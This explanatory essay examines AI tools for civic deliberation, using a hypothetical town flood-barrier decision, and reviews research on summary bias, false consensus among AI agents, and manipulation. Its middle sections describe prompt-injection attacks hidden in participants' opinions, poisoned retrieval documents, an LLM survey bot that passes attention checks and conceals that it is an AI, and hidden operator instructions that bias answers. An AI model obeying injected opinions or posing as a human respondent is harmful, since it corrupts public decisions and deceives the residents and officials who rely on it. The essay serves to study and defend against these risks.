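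The machine also relies on predicted preferences to decide which statements the group sees. Suppose the fifth resident wrote about Mill Lane but didn't mention pumps, and the model predicts a score of 5 for statement C instead of 9. Even the rule that favours the least satisfied member would then pick B. If the group never sees C, its real votes can't correct the mistake. The machine might also never draft statement C, because it had no special mechanism for producing varied candidates and only avoided exact duplicates.

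Tessler and colleagues (2026) accept that no model is likely to predict preferences perfectly, and that the errors may fall more heavily on people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. Still, the simulated election raised approval more than any other part of the machine, and its small, specially trained prediction model outperformed a much larger general-purpose LLM. A council that simply asks a chatbot to write a consensus statement would have neither the election nor the trained model.

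Summaries leave out more as groups grow. Five opinions of 65 words total 325 words, and the machine's statements averaged 126, which leaves room for most of the main points. Fort Collins had more than 4,000 long responses to analyse, so a 1,000-word summary would have less than a quarter of a word for each.

The 2026 paper suggests handling large groups in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for the whole town. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage, which makes the process easier to check. But stages can filter out a large minority. Suppose 30% of the residents oppose the barriers and are spread randomly among the tables, and each statement reports only the majority view. Opponents would outnumber supporters at about five of the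 100 tables and almost certainly in none of the ten clusters, so the final statement would show no opposition. A mediator that gave minorities proportional weight would do better, but it would have to succeed at all three stages.

### Wording that everyone can accept

Statement B won the highest average approval because each resident could interpret "fair" differently. The four may think it means that everyone shares the cost of the barriers, while the fifth thinks it means pumps for Mill Lane. They will discover that they disagree when the council writes its budget. Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking approval from very large groups could produce "short, bland statements", though the statements in their small groups were informative.

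Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, found some evidence of this problem on a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. They used the opinions from ten deliberations to compare ten ways of writing a consensus statement. Two LLM judges scored how well each statement represented the agents' views and, from 1 to 5, how easily a policymaker could act on it. The website's usual method, in which agents write and rank the statements, was the most representative, but the two judges scored it only 2.2 and 1.5 for how easily a policymaker could act on the result. A single LLM told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

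The two judges disagreed about how much the specific wording reduced representation. One judge found that the specific statements represented the agents better than a plain summary in 26% of comparisons, while the website's usual method did so in 62%. The other judge's figures were 87% and 93%. So the loss could be large or fairly small, and no human participants rated the statements to settle the question.

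### How much summaries leave out

Ordinary AI summaries involve no election or critiques, so a minority has fewer chances to correct them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions and ratings for testing such summaries. It contains 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Five LLMs summarised samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated a summary, partly on how well it reflected their view. The researchers trained a small judge model on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 LLMs.

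Opinions with unusual content scored about 0.036 lower for representation than the others on a scale from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to about 0.3 points on the human raters' five-point scale. Randomly chosen groups of opinions differed by only about 0.001. The gap for unusual opinions was similar for all 18 models, so switching to a different LLM would hardly have helped.

That average combines serious omissions with harmless ones. For example, a summary of how AI has changed people's lives can reasonably leave out the unusual opinion of someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha. For two of the questions, the researchers also asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. On tariffs, those who said yes scored up to 0.08 lower, or about 0.6 points on the raters' scale. On how AI had changed people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. Fewer than 10% of the people in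 the two kinds of minority belonged to both, so a check designed to protect one would miss most of the other.

The judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings, compared with 0.20 for the best general-purpose LLM. But if the judge tends to mark down unusual opinions, the summaries would look more biased than they are. The benchmark also has no summaries written by people, so it can't show whether a council official would leave out less.

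The researchers gave two models lists of 500 and 1,000 comments and checked whether those near the beginning or end received better coverage. The scores varied with no clear pattern, although the paper's introduction lists order bias among its findings. Summary quality depended more on the number of opinions than on their order. It rose as the input grew from 10 opinions to about 100, then levelled off.

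### False consensus among AI agents

Some systems have a group of AI agents discuss a question and agree on an answer. Medicine is a useful place to test them because many medical questions have known answers. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined six systems in which agents play specialists, discuss a case and combine their views. An AI auditor checked 14,400 cases for ten kinds of failure, including one in which at least one agent had the right answer but the system kept the majority's wrong one.

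This happened in 5.1% of cases. In one, an agent playing a radiologist correctly saw that the fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain were enlarged, but two other agents thought they were normal, and the system adopted their view. The auditor flagged this failure in just under 4% of the first steps where a system combined views or made a decision, and in 17% to 19% of such steps in the second and third rounds. Agents are more likely to keep discussing difficult cases, which may explain some of the increase.

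A rate of 5.1% is not high for a majority decision. If three independent doctors each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, two wrong doctors outvote a correct one in 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 9.6% of cases. The 5.1% is also a share of all cases, not just those with a correct minority, so it doesn't measure how often a correct dissenter loses. The auditor also makes mistakes. Medical experts reviewed a sample of 200 failures it had flagged, across all ten kinds, and rejected 48. They also found six failures among 200 items it had cleared.

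In 98% of cases, at least one agent repeated an initial view during the discussion instead of checking the case again. Agents also sometimes agreed for reasons that could not all be true. In one case, three specialist agents chose the same answer using incompatible rules for judging how far a cancer had spread, and the agent that combined their views dismissed this as a difference in terminology. A doctor who saw only the final answer would have thought that all three specialists supported it. Zhu and colleagues recommend showing doctors the votes, the dissenting reasons and any unresolved contradictions.

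Political questions have no answer key, so Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, used a measure from research on citizens' assemblies. Before and after a discussion, each participant rates a list of considerations and ranks several policies. For every pair of participants, researchers calculate how strongly their ratings of the considerations correlate and how strongly their policy rankings correlate. The group's score is the average over all pairs of:

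pair's score = 1 − 2 × (gap between the two correlations)

Two residents who disagree about both the considerations and the policies, with a correlation of −0.5 on each, get the maximum score of 1. Their disagreement makes sense, because they want different things for different reasons. If instead their policy rankings correlate at 0.9 but their views on the considerations at only 0.1, they score 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. They agree on what to do, but their views on the considerations don't explain why. A group can therefore score well by understanding its disagreements, even if it never resolves them.

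Flechtner reports on 1,980 runs with groups of five AI agents, covering 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. A third of the runs were controls, in which agents answered the survey twice without a discussion. When agents had detailed instructions on how to deliberate, discussion raised their groups' score by about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies, and the confidence interval for the AI gain included zero. The agents' discussions were about as polite and well argued as human ones, so a reader of the transcripts would probably not have noticed how small the gain was.

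The AI groups also began with only about a third of the variety of views in the human assemblies, partly because most of the AI groups were five copies of one model. Groups that mixed models from different companies started with about half the human variety. In a small trial, Flechtner gave the agents personas based on real participants' survey answers. The agents' views then varied more than people's did, but discussion still did not raise the score. These results are a good reason not to replace a citizens' assembly with AI agents. They are much weaker evidence about the Habermas Machine, whose participants are people.

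### Does approval show that people reasoned together?

Flechtner's separate objection to the Habermas Machine is that participants' approval shows the machine can write statements people like, but not that participants considered one another's reasons. They may have understood the other side and changed their minds, or the machine may have written something nobody minded. The 2024 results fit both explanations, and Flechtner suggests using the measure of reasons and policies to tell them apart.

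Some critics reject the aim of consensus. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around consensus. On this view, a machine that searches for the most acceptable text turns deliberation into a product. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts that the 2024 findings are statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. The people who used the machine never met, so they had no chance to build such relationships.

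Seeking approval can also preserve a group's ignorance. In the earlier example, three councillors all knew the same four reasons for site B, while the six reasons for site A were scattered among them. Each would approve a statement recommending B. A mediator that reads everything they write is unusually well placed to notice that A has more reasons in its favour. But if it chooses the statement they are most likely to approve, it may recommend B anyway, and their approval would look like confirmation that B is the better site.

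The machine's supporters can reply that it did respond to dissent. Groups preferred the statements that took account of their critiques, and minorities seem to have gained influence at that stage, judging by the similarity measure. In surveys after the 2024 experiments, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one. This is some evidence that they thought about one another's reasons, though it is self-reported.

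Human mediators also leave views out. When 155 outside raters compared the machine's statements with the human mediators', they detected no difference in whether the statements included the minority view. They found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority view.

Without AI tools, large groups may deliberate very little. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, note that citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, while public hearings favour people with spare time and confidence. Officials who invite written comments from everyone often struggle to make sense of them. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to help people reflect, to summarise their contributions and to keep discussions civil, while people draw the conclusions. They accept that AI summaries often under-represent minority views, and regard this as a problem for designers to solve.

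If the council wants a plan that residents will tolerate, their approval is direct evidence that it has one. The objection matters more if the council treats the statement as evidence that the barriers are a good idea, because it then also needs to know whether anyone answered the warning about Mill Lane.

### Several statements instead of one

A group can publish a small set of statements instead of forcing everyone into one. Sara Fish and colleagues developed a method that uses LLMs to write such a set, with mathematical guarantees of proportional representation. Roughly, if 1,000 residents get five statements and any 200 of them would all rate some other statement highly, at least one of those 200 must get a statement they like at least as much. A group of 100 gets this guarantee only if the set has at least ten statements, and one person in Mill Lane would never get it in practice.

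The guarantee also assumes that the LLM can draft the right statements and predict how people would rate them. Flechtner doubts that LLMs can do this on contested topics, but Flechtner's experiments tested how AI agents reason among themselves, not how well they predict a resident's preferences from that resident's own words. If the predictions are poor, the set of statements can satisfy the mathematical condition for the predicted ratings but not for the residents' actual ratings.

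### Helping people to dissent

A mediator can't include an objection that nobody dares to raise. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested two AI tools meant to support dissent. They put 96 Korean participants into online groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions steered the junior towards a different option from the seniors, and the seniors decided whether the junior deserved a bonus. Each group made one decision without AI and another with one of the tools. The first tool regularly posted its own counterarguments to the majority view. The second did this too, but it also rephrased any private messages the junior sent it and posted them as its own.

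Juniors' average satisfaction with the decision process was 3.8 out of 7 without AI. It rose to 4.9 with the tool that only posted counterarguments, but fell to 2.9 with the tool that passed on their messages. With the second tool, juniors' sense that they could safely speak up also fell, from 4.3 to 3.2. They had expected the AI to get their views taken seriously, then watched the seniors dismiss them. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

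Juniors who could send private messages typed somewhat more in the discussion, but the difference was not statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. Only 12 juniors used each tool, and all defended positions the researchers had assigned. Final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time. The tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether either tool improved decisions. It does suggest that people can give a dissenter's view less weight when an AI presents it as its own than when a colleague voices it.

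### Keeping the disagreement on record

Zaghouani proposes letting participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them, normally up to three times per round. The system would find out which contributions shaped a clause by removing some of them, rewriting the statement and checking what changed. Every draft would also need a line naming the conflicts that remain. Zaghouani has not tested these ideas, and participants may rarely challenge a clause. On the website that Low and colleagues studied, only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion for them ever revised one. People who wrote their own opinions might take more interest, but a council shouldn't assume that everyone who leaves a clause unchallenged agrees with it.

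A mediator can also state the disagreement outright. In a 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues allow for statements in which a group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another, which could serve as an agenda for further discussion. For the five residents, the statement might read: "Four of us want barriers every spring. One objects that they would flood Mill Lane. All five of us could accept the barriers if Mill Lane had pumps." From those 28 words, the council would know what it still had to decide.

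## Manipulating the participants, the inputs and the tool

Even a statement that records a disagreement faithfully will mislead the council if some of the residents do not exist or did not mean what they wrote. Suppose a company that sells flood barriers wants the town to buy more of them. It could invent residents who support the purchase, write a letter that interferes with the AI summariser, publish alarming articles for the AI forecaster to find, or get its allies to vote tactically. It could also win over the official who sets up the tools. These methods affect different stages of the decision, so a defence against one may not stop another.

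### Fake participants

In October 2023 the UK's health department asked the public about its plans to restrict disposable vapes. It received 118,756 responses and judged that bots had sent 90,835 of them, or 76%. *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (University of Bath, 2026) describes Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore's study of the episode. Almost all the flagged responses opposed the restrictions. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) quotes a press report that 79.6% of the valid responses supported them. If everyone answered that question, counting the bots' responses would have cut the apparent support to about 19%.

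The department left the flagged responses out, and the ban went ahead. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) notes that all but two of the bots answered only three questions and none wrote any text. News reports such as Bowthorpe's *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (2026) attributed the responses to AI, but a simple script could have ticked the boxes. Nobody has identified the sender, and Maani and Gilmore could not check how the department flagged the responses.

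Individually worded letters are harder to filter out. In June 2025 the air quality authority for the Los Angeles region considered fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters, and it expected the fees to help prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. Its agenda items normally attract a handful of comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 opposing messages through CiviClick, a campaign platform that advertises AI help with writing customised letters. The board rejected the proposal seven to five.

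GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that the authority asked some of the senders whether they had written the messages. According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, it contacted about 175 people. Only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the messages. That is alarming, but three out of five is compatible with a true share of unaware senders from about 15% to 95%. People who discover that someone has used their name may also be especially likely to reply.

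It is also unclear how the campaign used AI, and the authority did not conclude that AI wrote the messages. The headline's claim that the messages swayed the decision is plausible but unproven. The consultant behind the campaign said almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge the rules in court.

Fake letters can push a genuine concern out of an AI summary without mentioning it. Suppose 1,000 residents write to the council, 40 of them about flooding in Mill Lane, and the summary includes every theme that appears in at least 3% of the letters. The flooding appears in 4%, so it is included. If the barrier company adds 400 fake letters about house prices, the flooding's share falls to 2.9% and the summary leaves it out.

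Fake residents would also weaken the guarantee of proportional representation in Fish and colleagues' method. With 1,000 residents and five statements, the guarantee covers any group of 200 who agree. If the company adds 250 invented residents, the threshold rises to 250. The invented residents then qualify for a statement of their own, and a group of 200 real residents no longer does.

### AI respondents in surveys

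AI can also answer online surveys, which a council might commission if it distrusts letters. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that uses OpenAI's o4-mini to play invented respondents. Each respondent has an age, income, education and home state, gives answers consistent with earlier ones, and makes plausible typing mistakes. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch bots and careless people. It nearly always declined tasks that would have revealed it was an AI, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly.

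Very few fake respondents can change the result of a close poll. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents. A one-point lead in a poll of that size is 16 people, so 17 fake supporters of the other candidate would reverse it. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed the leader in these polls. An attacker would still have to get them into a survey company's pool and then into the sample. Polls that choose people at random by telephone number or address are probably immune.

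In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI respondents on seven platforms. They first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people in person and on various AI agents, and kept the five that caught many agents but few people. One measured typing patterns, and others hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Depending on the platform, between 6% and 41% of respondents failed at least one of the five, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person. The lowest rate, on Prolific, was not significantly different from the in-person rate.

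A study funded by Prolific found even fewer AI responses. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Mechanical Turk also had the highest rate in Zhang and colleagues' study. The flagged answers were so poor that they probably came from old-fashioned scripts. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outside researchers test its detector. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific, reply that Westwood and others have overstated the danger.

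Zhang and colleagues consider it unlikely that many sophisticated agents escaped their tests, partly because of the cost. With a person's help, the commercial agent ChatGPT Atlas passed the tests about a third of the time, but the only agent that always passed came from a designer who knew all the tests. That agent cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, which would deter anyone doing surveys for money but would hardly deter a political campaign. A campaign could run 52 such respondents for $324, plus the cost of obtaining accounts, and that would be enough to change the leader in any of Westwood's seven polls.

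Most people who send AI to answer surveys probably don't care about the results. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, describe them as participants trying to earn a few dollars. Some people who take surveys themselves also get help with their answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. AI-written answers like these aren't meant to favour anyone, but they can still introduce errors that the models share.

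Fake participants can also influence real people before their views are counted. In 2025 it emerged that University of Zurich researchers had used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some comments described invented personal experiences, and the forum's members did not know they were arguing with AI. If a council removed such accounts from a consultation, the results would still include the views of any residents they had persuaded.

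### Hidden instructions in people's opinions

A single participant may be able to take over an AI mediator through prompt injection, which means submitting an "opinion" that contains new instructions for the LLM. This can work because an LLM receives both its instructions and the participants' opinions as text, and can't always tell them apart.

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested such attacks on opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments. Each group had between three and six opinions on a question such as whether Scotland should leave the UK. Seven small LLMs wrote a consensus statement for each group, then wrote another after an attack had replaced one of the opinions. Another model classified each statement as agreeing with the proposal, disagreeing with it or taking no clear position. The analysis used only cases in which the original statement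 matched the majority's view. The attacks often succeeded:

| Original statement | Moved to agreement by attacks in favour | Moved to disagreement by attacks against |
|---|---|---|
| No clear position | 79.2% | 49.2% |
| Opposite position | 58% | 35.3% |

The attacks used five approaches: direct orders, claims that the group could never agree, emotional appeals, false authorities and invented statistics. The first two worked best, which suggests that the models were following instructions more than responding to persuasion. For nearly all the models, attacks favouring the positions of right-wing unionist parties succeeded more often than attacks favouring those of left-wing parties seeking independence, so if both sides attacked the same discussion, their attacks might not cancel out.

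Some of these changes might have been reasonable. If two members support a proposal and two oppose it, replacing one opponent with a supporter creates a real majority of three to one, and a good mediator should report it. Gudiño-Rosero compared the attacks with the original opinions, but not with groups in which one member had honestly switched sides, so the 79.2% overstates the damage by an unknown amount. The 58% is stronger evidence, because one switch can't overturn a majority of four to one.

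The tests also left out two of the Habermas Machine's protections, the simulated election and the vote by members, who would probably notice if a statement ignored most of what they had written. An officer who pastes 4,000 letters into a chatbot and reads only the summary doesn't have these protections either.

Gudiño-Rosero tried several defences on one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Without a defence, 57.9% of its statements changed position under attack. A detector that replaced suspicious opinions with a deletion notice caught 99.3% of the attacks and flagged no genuine opinions, but the rate fell only to 47.7%. Since so little attack text was left, most of the remaining changes probably came from the model's difficulty in working out what most of the other members thought. Reducing each opinion to a position and a list of reasons lowered the rate to 41.6%, and training the model to count the positions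 before it wrote lowered it to 20.2%.

Even without an attack, the model with these defences produced a statement that took a different position from the unprotected model's in about 15% of cases. Lists of reasons can also lose the nuance of what people wrote. If a council only needs to know which side has a majority, it is simpler to have residents tick a box and count the answers with ordinary software. The LLM then only has to summarise the reasons.

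### Planted evidence

An attacker who can't take part in a discussion may still manipulate the tool through the material it looks up. AI forecasters search the news, and anyone can publish a web page. Gudiño-Rosero notes that some academics have already hidden instructions in their papers to influence LLMs that review them. A false report with no hidden instructions is harder to screen out, because it looks like any other evidence.

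Wei Zou and colleagues showed in *PoisonedRAG* that an attacker may need only a little false material. They added five misleading texts for each target question to a collection of millions, and LLMs that searched the collection gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The search selected these texts because they closely resembled the question. The millions of other documents gave no protection because most of them never reached the LLMs.

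Small changes to a forecast help attackers most when it is close to the threshold for a decision. If the forecast would be 4% without manipulation, the barrier company can get it past the council's 5% threshold by moving it to 6%, which raises the odds by about half. One invented report of deep snow upstream might do that. The councillors would question a forecast of 60%, but 6% would not look suspicious.

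Consulting several AI forecasters offers little protection if they all find the company's article, because their agreement would then reflect that one source. A better check is to rerun the forecast with each important source left out in turn. If removing one unfamiliar website moves the forecast from 6% to 4%, someone at the council should check the website's claims with the person who measures the snow.

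### Voting rules that reward false answers

Real participants can manipulate a vote by lying about their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that voters can sometimes gain by doing this under almost every voting rule. Their theorem applies when voters rank the options without ties and may submit any ranking, and the rule picks a single winner without any element of chance. If at least three options can win, either the rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins, or for some preferences a voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking while everyone else votes honestly.

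Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, give an example with three voters that also fits the council. Suppose the option with the most first choices wins, and a tie goes to the wall ahead of the other options:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | Wall | Barriers | Pumps |
| Councillor 2 | Barriers | Pumps | Wall |
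| Councillor 3 | Pumps | Barriers | Wall |

If everyone votes honestly, each option gets one vote and the wall, the third councillor's least favourite option, wins the tie. If the third councillor puts barriers first instead of pumps, barriers win by two votes to one.

The false vote arguably improved the decision, because two of the three councillors prefer barriers to the wall and two prefer barriers to pumps. But it also made the record less accurate. Anyone who later reads the votes, or an AI summary of them, will conclude that pumps were nobody's first choice.

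People can also exaggerate when they score statements. When the five residents scored three statements about the barriers, the vague promise of fairness won with an average of 7.6, while barriers alone and barriers with pumps each averaged 7.4. If the fifth resident had given 0 to the promise and to barriers alone, barriers with pumps would have won. If the other four had then given 0 to everything except barriers alone, barriers alone would have won, and their scores would no longer have shown that they could accept the pumps.

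It is not yet clear how well LLMs find such opportunities. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a test with 600 small elections, in half of which a voter can gain by voting falsely, but they have so far published only baselines for comparison. In the elections that a voter could manipulate, a randomly chosen ballot improved that voter's result 22% of the time.

Manipulating a vote may not require an LLM. Five options have only 120 possible rankings, and ordinary software can try them all if it knows how everyone else will vote. Normally nobody has that information, which protects many real votes from manipulation. But an AI mediator that predicts how each participant will rank the statements produces it, and anyone who obtained the predictions could use them to work out the most effective false answer.

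### Manipulating a prediction market

Someone who wants a prediction market to show a particular price can trade until it does. Suppose the council watches a market on whether the river will flood, and the true chance is 4%. A contract that pays one dollar if it floods trades at 5 cents until the barrier company buys enough contracts to raise the price to 12 cents. Someone who knows the true chance can then expect to earn 8 cents on each contract they sell, instead of 1 cent. On 10,000 contracts, the expected profit rises from $100 to $800, which may be enough to pay for a trip upstream to measure the snow.

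In a 2009 model by Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea, a manipulator can make a prediction market's price more accurate on average. Traders know that someone may be manipulating the price but are unsure what price the manipulator wants. They allow for the manipulator's average target, so it has no effect on the price. When the target is less predictable, informed traders can earn more by trading against the manipulator, so more traders pay for information, which can make the price more accurate.

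The correction depends on informed traders having enough money and time. To test how quickly prices recover, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi made trades that shifted the price in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people mainly trade with play money, and then recorded prices every hour. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, more trading and an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate. A market on one town's river would probably have few traders, and the council might have to decide within a week.

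Traders may also have less to gain from correcting a price if someone can interfere with how the contract is settled. Polymarket, a real-money exchange, had two such cases in 2025. In the March case, a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States paid out as "yes" before there was a deal. Polymarket's disputed results are decided by a vote among holders of a digital token, and one holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes.

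The second case, in November, involved a contract on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad. The contract relied on a map from the Institute for the Study of War, which said that someone had made an unauthorised edit to it shortly before the contract was settled. Hanson and Oprea's argument does not cover such cases, because traders who were right about the event can still lose their money. Traders who expect this have less reason to pay for information.

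### What the operator can change

The people who run a tool can steer its result without making it produce anything false. The OECD's *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation* points out that human choices shape an AI system at every stage, from selecting the model to adjusting it. Governments that lack the skills for this work often buy their tools from companies, so a contractor may make these choices.

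The most obvious choice is how to word the question. Residents would probably answer "Should the town protect its homes with barriers?" differently from "Should the town spend a million a year on barriers that push water into Mill Lane?", though both could describe the same plan. Even an accurate summary of their answers would keep any bias the wording introduced.

The order of the questions can matter just as much. Suppose the councillors have these preferences instead:

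| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | Wall | Barriers | Pumps |
| Councillor 2 | Barriers | Pumps | Wall |
| Councillor 3 | Pumps | Wall | Barriers |

In votes between two options, the wall beats barriers, barriers beat pumps, and pumps beat the wall, each time by two votes to one. If the council first votes between the wall and barriers, then puts the winner against pumps, pumps win. Starting with barriers against pumps leads to the wall, and starting with pumps against the wall leads to barriers. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the result, even though every count is accurate.

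An operator can also choose what the tool optimises, and that choice alone changed the winning statement for the five residents. The operator can also run the tool repeatedly and publish only the most convenient version. If each run has a 10% chance of producing the operator's preferred wording, 20 runs have an 88% chance of producing it at least once.

Instructions to the model are even harder for outsiders to notice. Westwood's program named China 86.3% of the time when asked about America's main military rival. After Westwood added one sentence telling it never to give answers that were negative towards China, it named China only 11.7% of the time, and no single answer would have revealed the instruction.

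A model's bias can affect its users' decisions as well as its own answers. In 2025, Jillian Fisher and colleagues asked about 300 Americans to divide a city's spare money among schools, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Participants discussed the budget with an LLM, which in some groups had a hidden liberal or conservative bias. Those given a biased model moved their budgets towards its bias, even when it conflicted with their own party's views. The experiment can't show whether the effect would last through weeks of public debate.

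In a much larger British experiment, also in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested deliberate persuasion by having nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 LLMs. Special training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more so. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. Fact-checking could therefore catch some persuasive models, but not one that misleads people by choosing which true facts to mention.

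Officials who dislike a tool's verdict can also try to change it by arguing with the tool. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, asked two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which of two answers was better. The models' verdicts were stable when the question was repeated, but 49% changed when someone argued for the other answer. Claims that experts disagreed were more effective than reasons, and 64% of the reversals were harmful.

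In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to argue for without regard to the model's first verdict. The models then moved towards that answer no more than they did after a neutral request to reconsider. Being challenged may have influenced them more than the argument did. Whatever the cause, a council should keep a record of the tool's first verdict and any conversation that followed it.

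### Defences and what they cost

Identity checks are the most direct defence against invented people. If residents need a code that the council posts to their home, the barrier company can't easily invent 400 residents. But some people will not comment if they have to identify themselves, perhaps because they rent from a councillor or work for the company. People without a fixed address may not be able to take part. Planning Magazine quotes specialists who suggest asking only for a postcode, or letting people comment anonymously once someone has verified them. Asking only for a postcode protects privacy better than a full identity check, but a postcode is easy to fake.

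Less intrusive barriers can exclude people too. An Irish appeals body for environmental information stopped accepting appeals by email in 2026 after receiving long AI-generated submissions with errors and irrelevant references. People must now appeal through its website or by post. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that staff liked the web form's word limit but worried about access for people who are less comfortable with technology. One official pointed out that anyone could paste AI text into the form. Each appeal costs €50, which should discourage mass submissions but could discourage people with little money.

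California has tried to settle the matter by law. The February version of a bill, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026), stated that AI systems do not count as a "person" or "member of the public" under several open-government laws. Legislators later amended the bill, and it became law in September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). Such a definition may let agencies disregard comments from machines, but they still have to identify those comments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) notes that AI has helped people to draft comments and take part. A resident who struggles to write may depend on that help.

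Screening can exclude real people even when its error rate is low. Zhang and colleagues' five best tests wrongly flagged 2.4% of people. Suppose 4,000 residents and 40 bots respond to a consultation, and the tests catch every bot. They would also flag 96 residents, so 71% of the flagged responses would come from real people. The risk may be higher for residents who dictate their answers, because they make unusually few keystrokes, and for blind residents, whose screen readers could read hidden text aloud. A council should give people a way to confirm that they are real before it discards their responses.

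Publishing the rules protects residents from the operator but can help outside attackers. If the council announces the question, the model, its instructions and the voting rule in advance, officials can't quietly change them to get a better result. But in Zhang and colleagues' study, the only agent that evaded the bot tests every time came from the designer who knew the tests, and Gudiño-Rosero warns that attackers will study any published detector until they find a way around it. The council could publish everything that affects how it combines opinions but keep the details of its bot tests secret and change them regularly. An outside auditor could check that the secret tests do not favour one side.

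Independent reruns would expose an operator who had picked the most convenient of 20 summaries, but whoever does them needs the original letters, which may contain names, addresses and medical details. Removing these details protects the residents but can also remove what made a letter important, such as the fact that its writer lives in Mill Lane. Reruns can't detect fake participants, because the second team would receive the same fake letters. Similarly, rerunning a forecast won't correct for a planted article if the search finds it again.

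The council could avoid many of these problems by inviting people at random from its list of addresses, because a company couldn't then sign up invented residents. But far fewer people would take part. If 4% of the town's residents are worried about Mill Lane, a random group of 50 has a 13% chance of including none of them. The council would still need to accept letters from everyone else, but it could read them for arguments and facts the group had missed, without counting how many people sent each one.

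## Trusting forecasts beyond what they were tested on

A forecasting tool can mislead its users even if nobody has tampered with it. Suppose the town council buys an AI forecaster with an excellent record on elections, share prices and sports results. The councillors may assume it will be just as good at forecasting floods, and stop comparing its forecasts with what they can see from the bridge.

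### How AI systems caught up with superforecasters

Much of the evidence on AI forecasters comes from ForecastBench. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, explains that this test poses 500 yes-or-no questions about future events every two weeks. Software generates half of them, the "dataset questions", from records such as share prices and counts of riots. The other half, the "market questions", come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One market question was whether a person would set foot on Mars by 2030.

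Forecasters who join at different times answer different questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, adjusts their scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's squared error from the forecaster's, so a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. For example, if the market gives 70% to an event that happens, its squared error is 0.09. A forecaster who gave 80% has a squared error of 0.04 and an adjusted score of −0.05.

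In 2024, *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* found that LLMs did significantly worse than superforecasters. By July 2026 several AI systems had likely caught up, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

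The Institute cautioned that the difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), so the data are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it. It also noted that the superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024, and that the statistical adjustment linking their questions to the new ones becomes less reliable with time.

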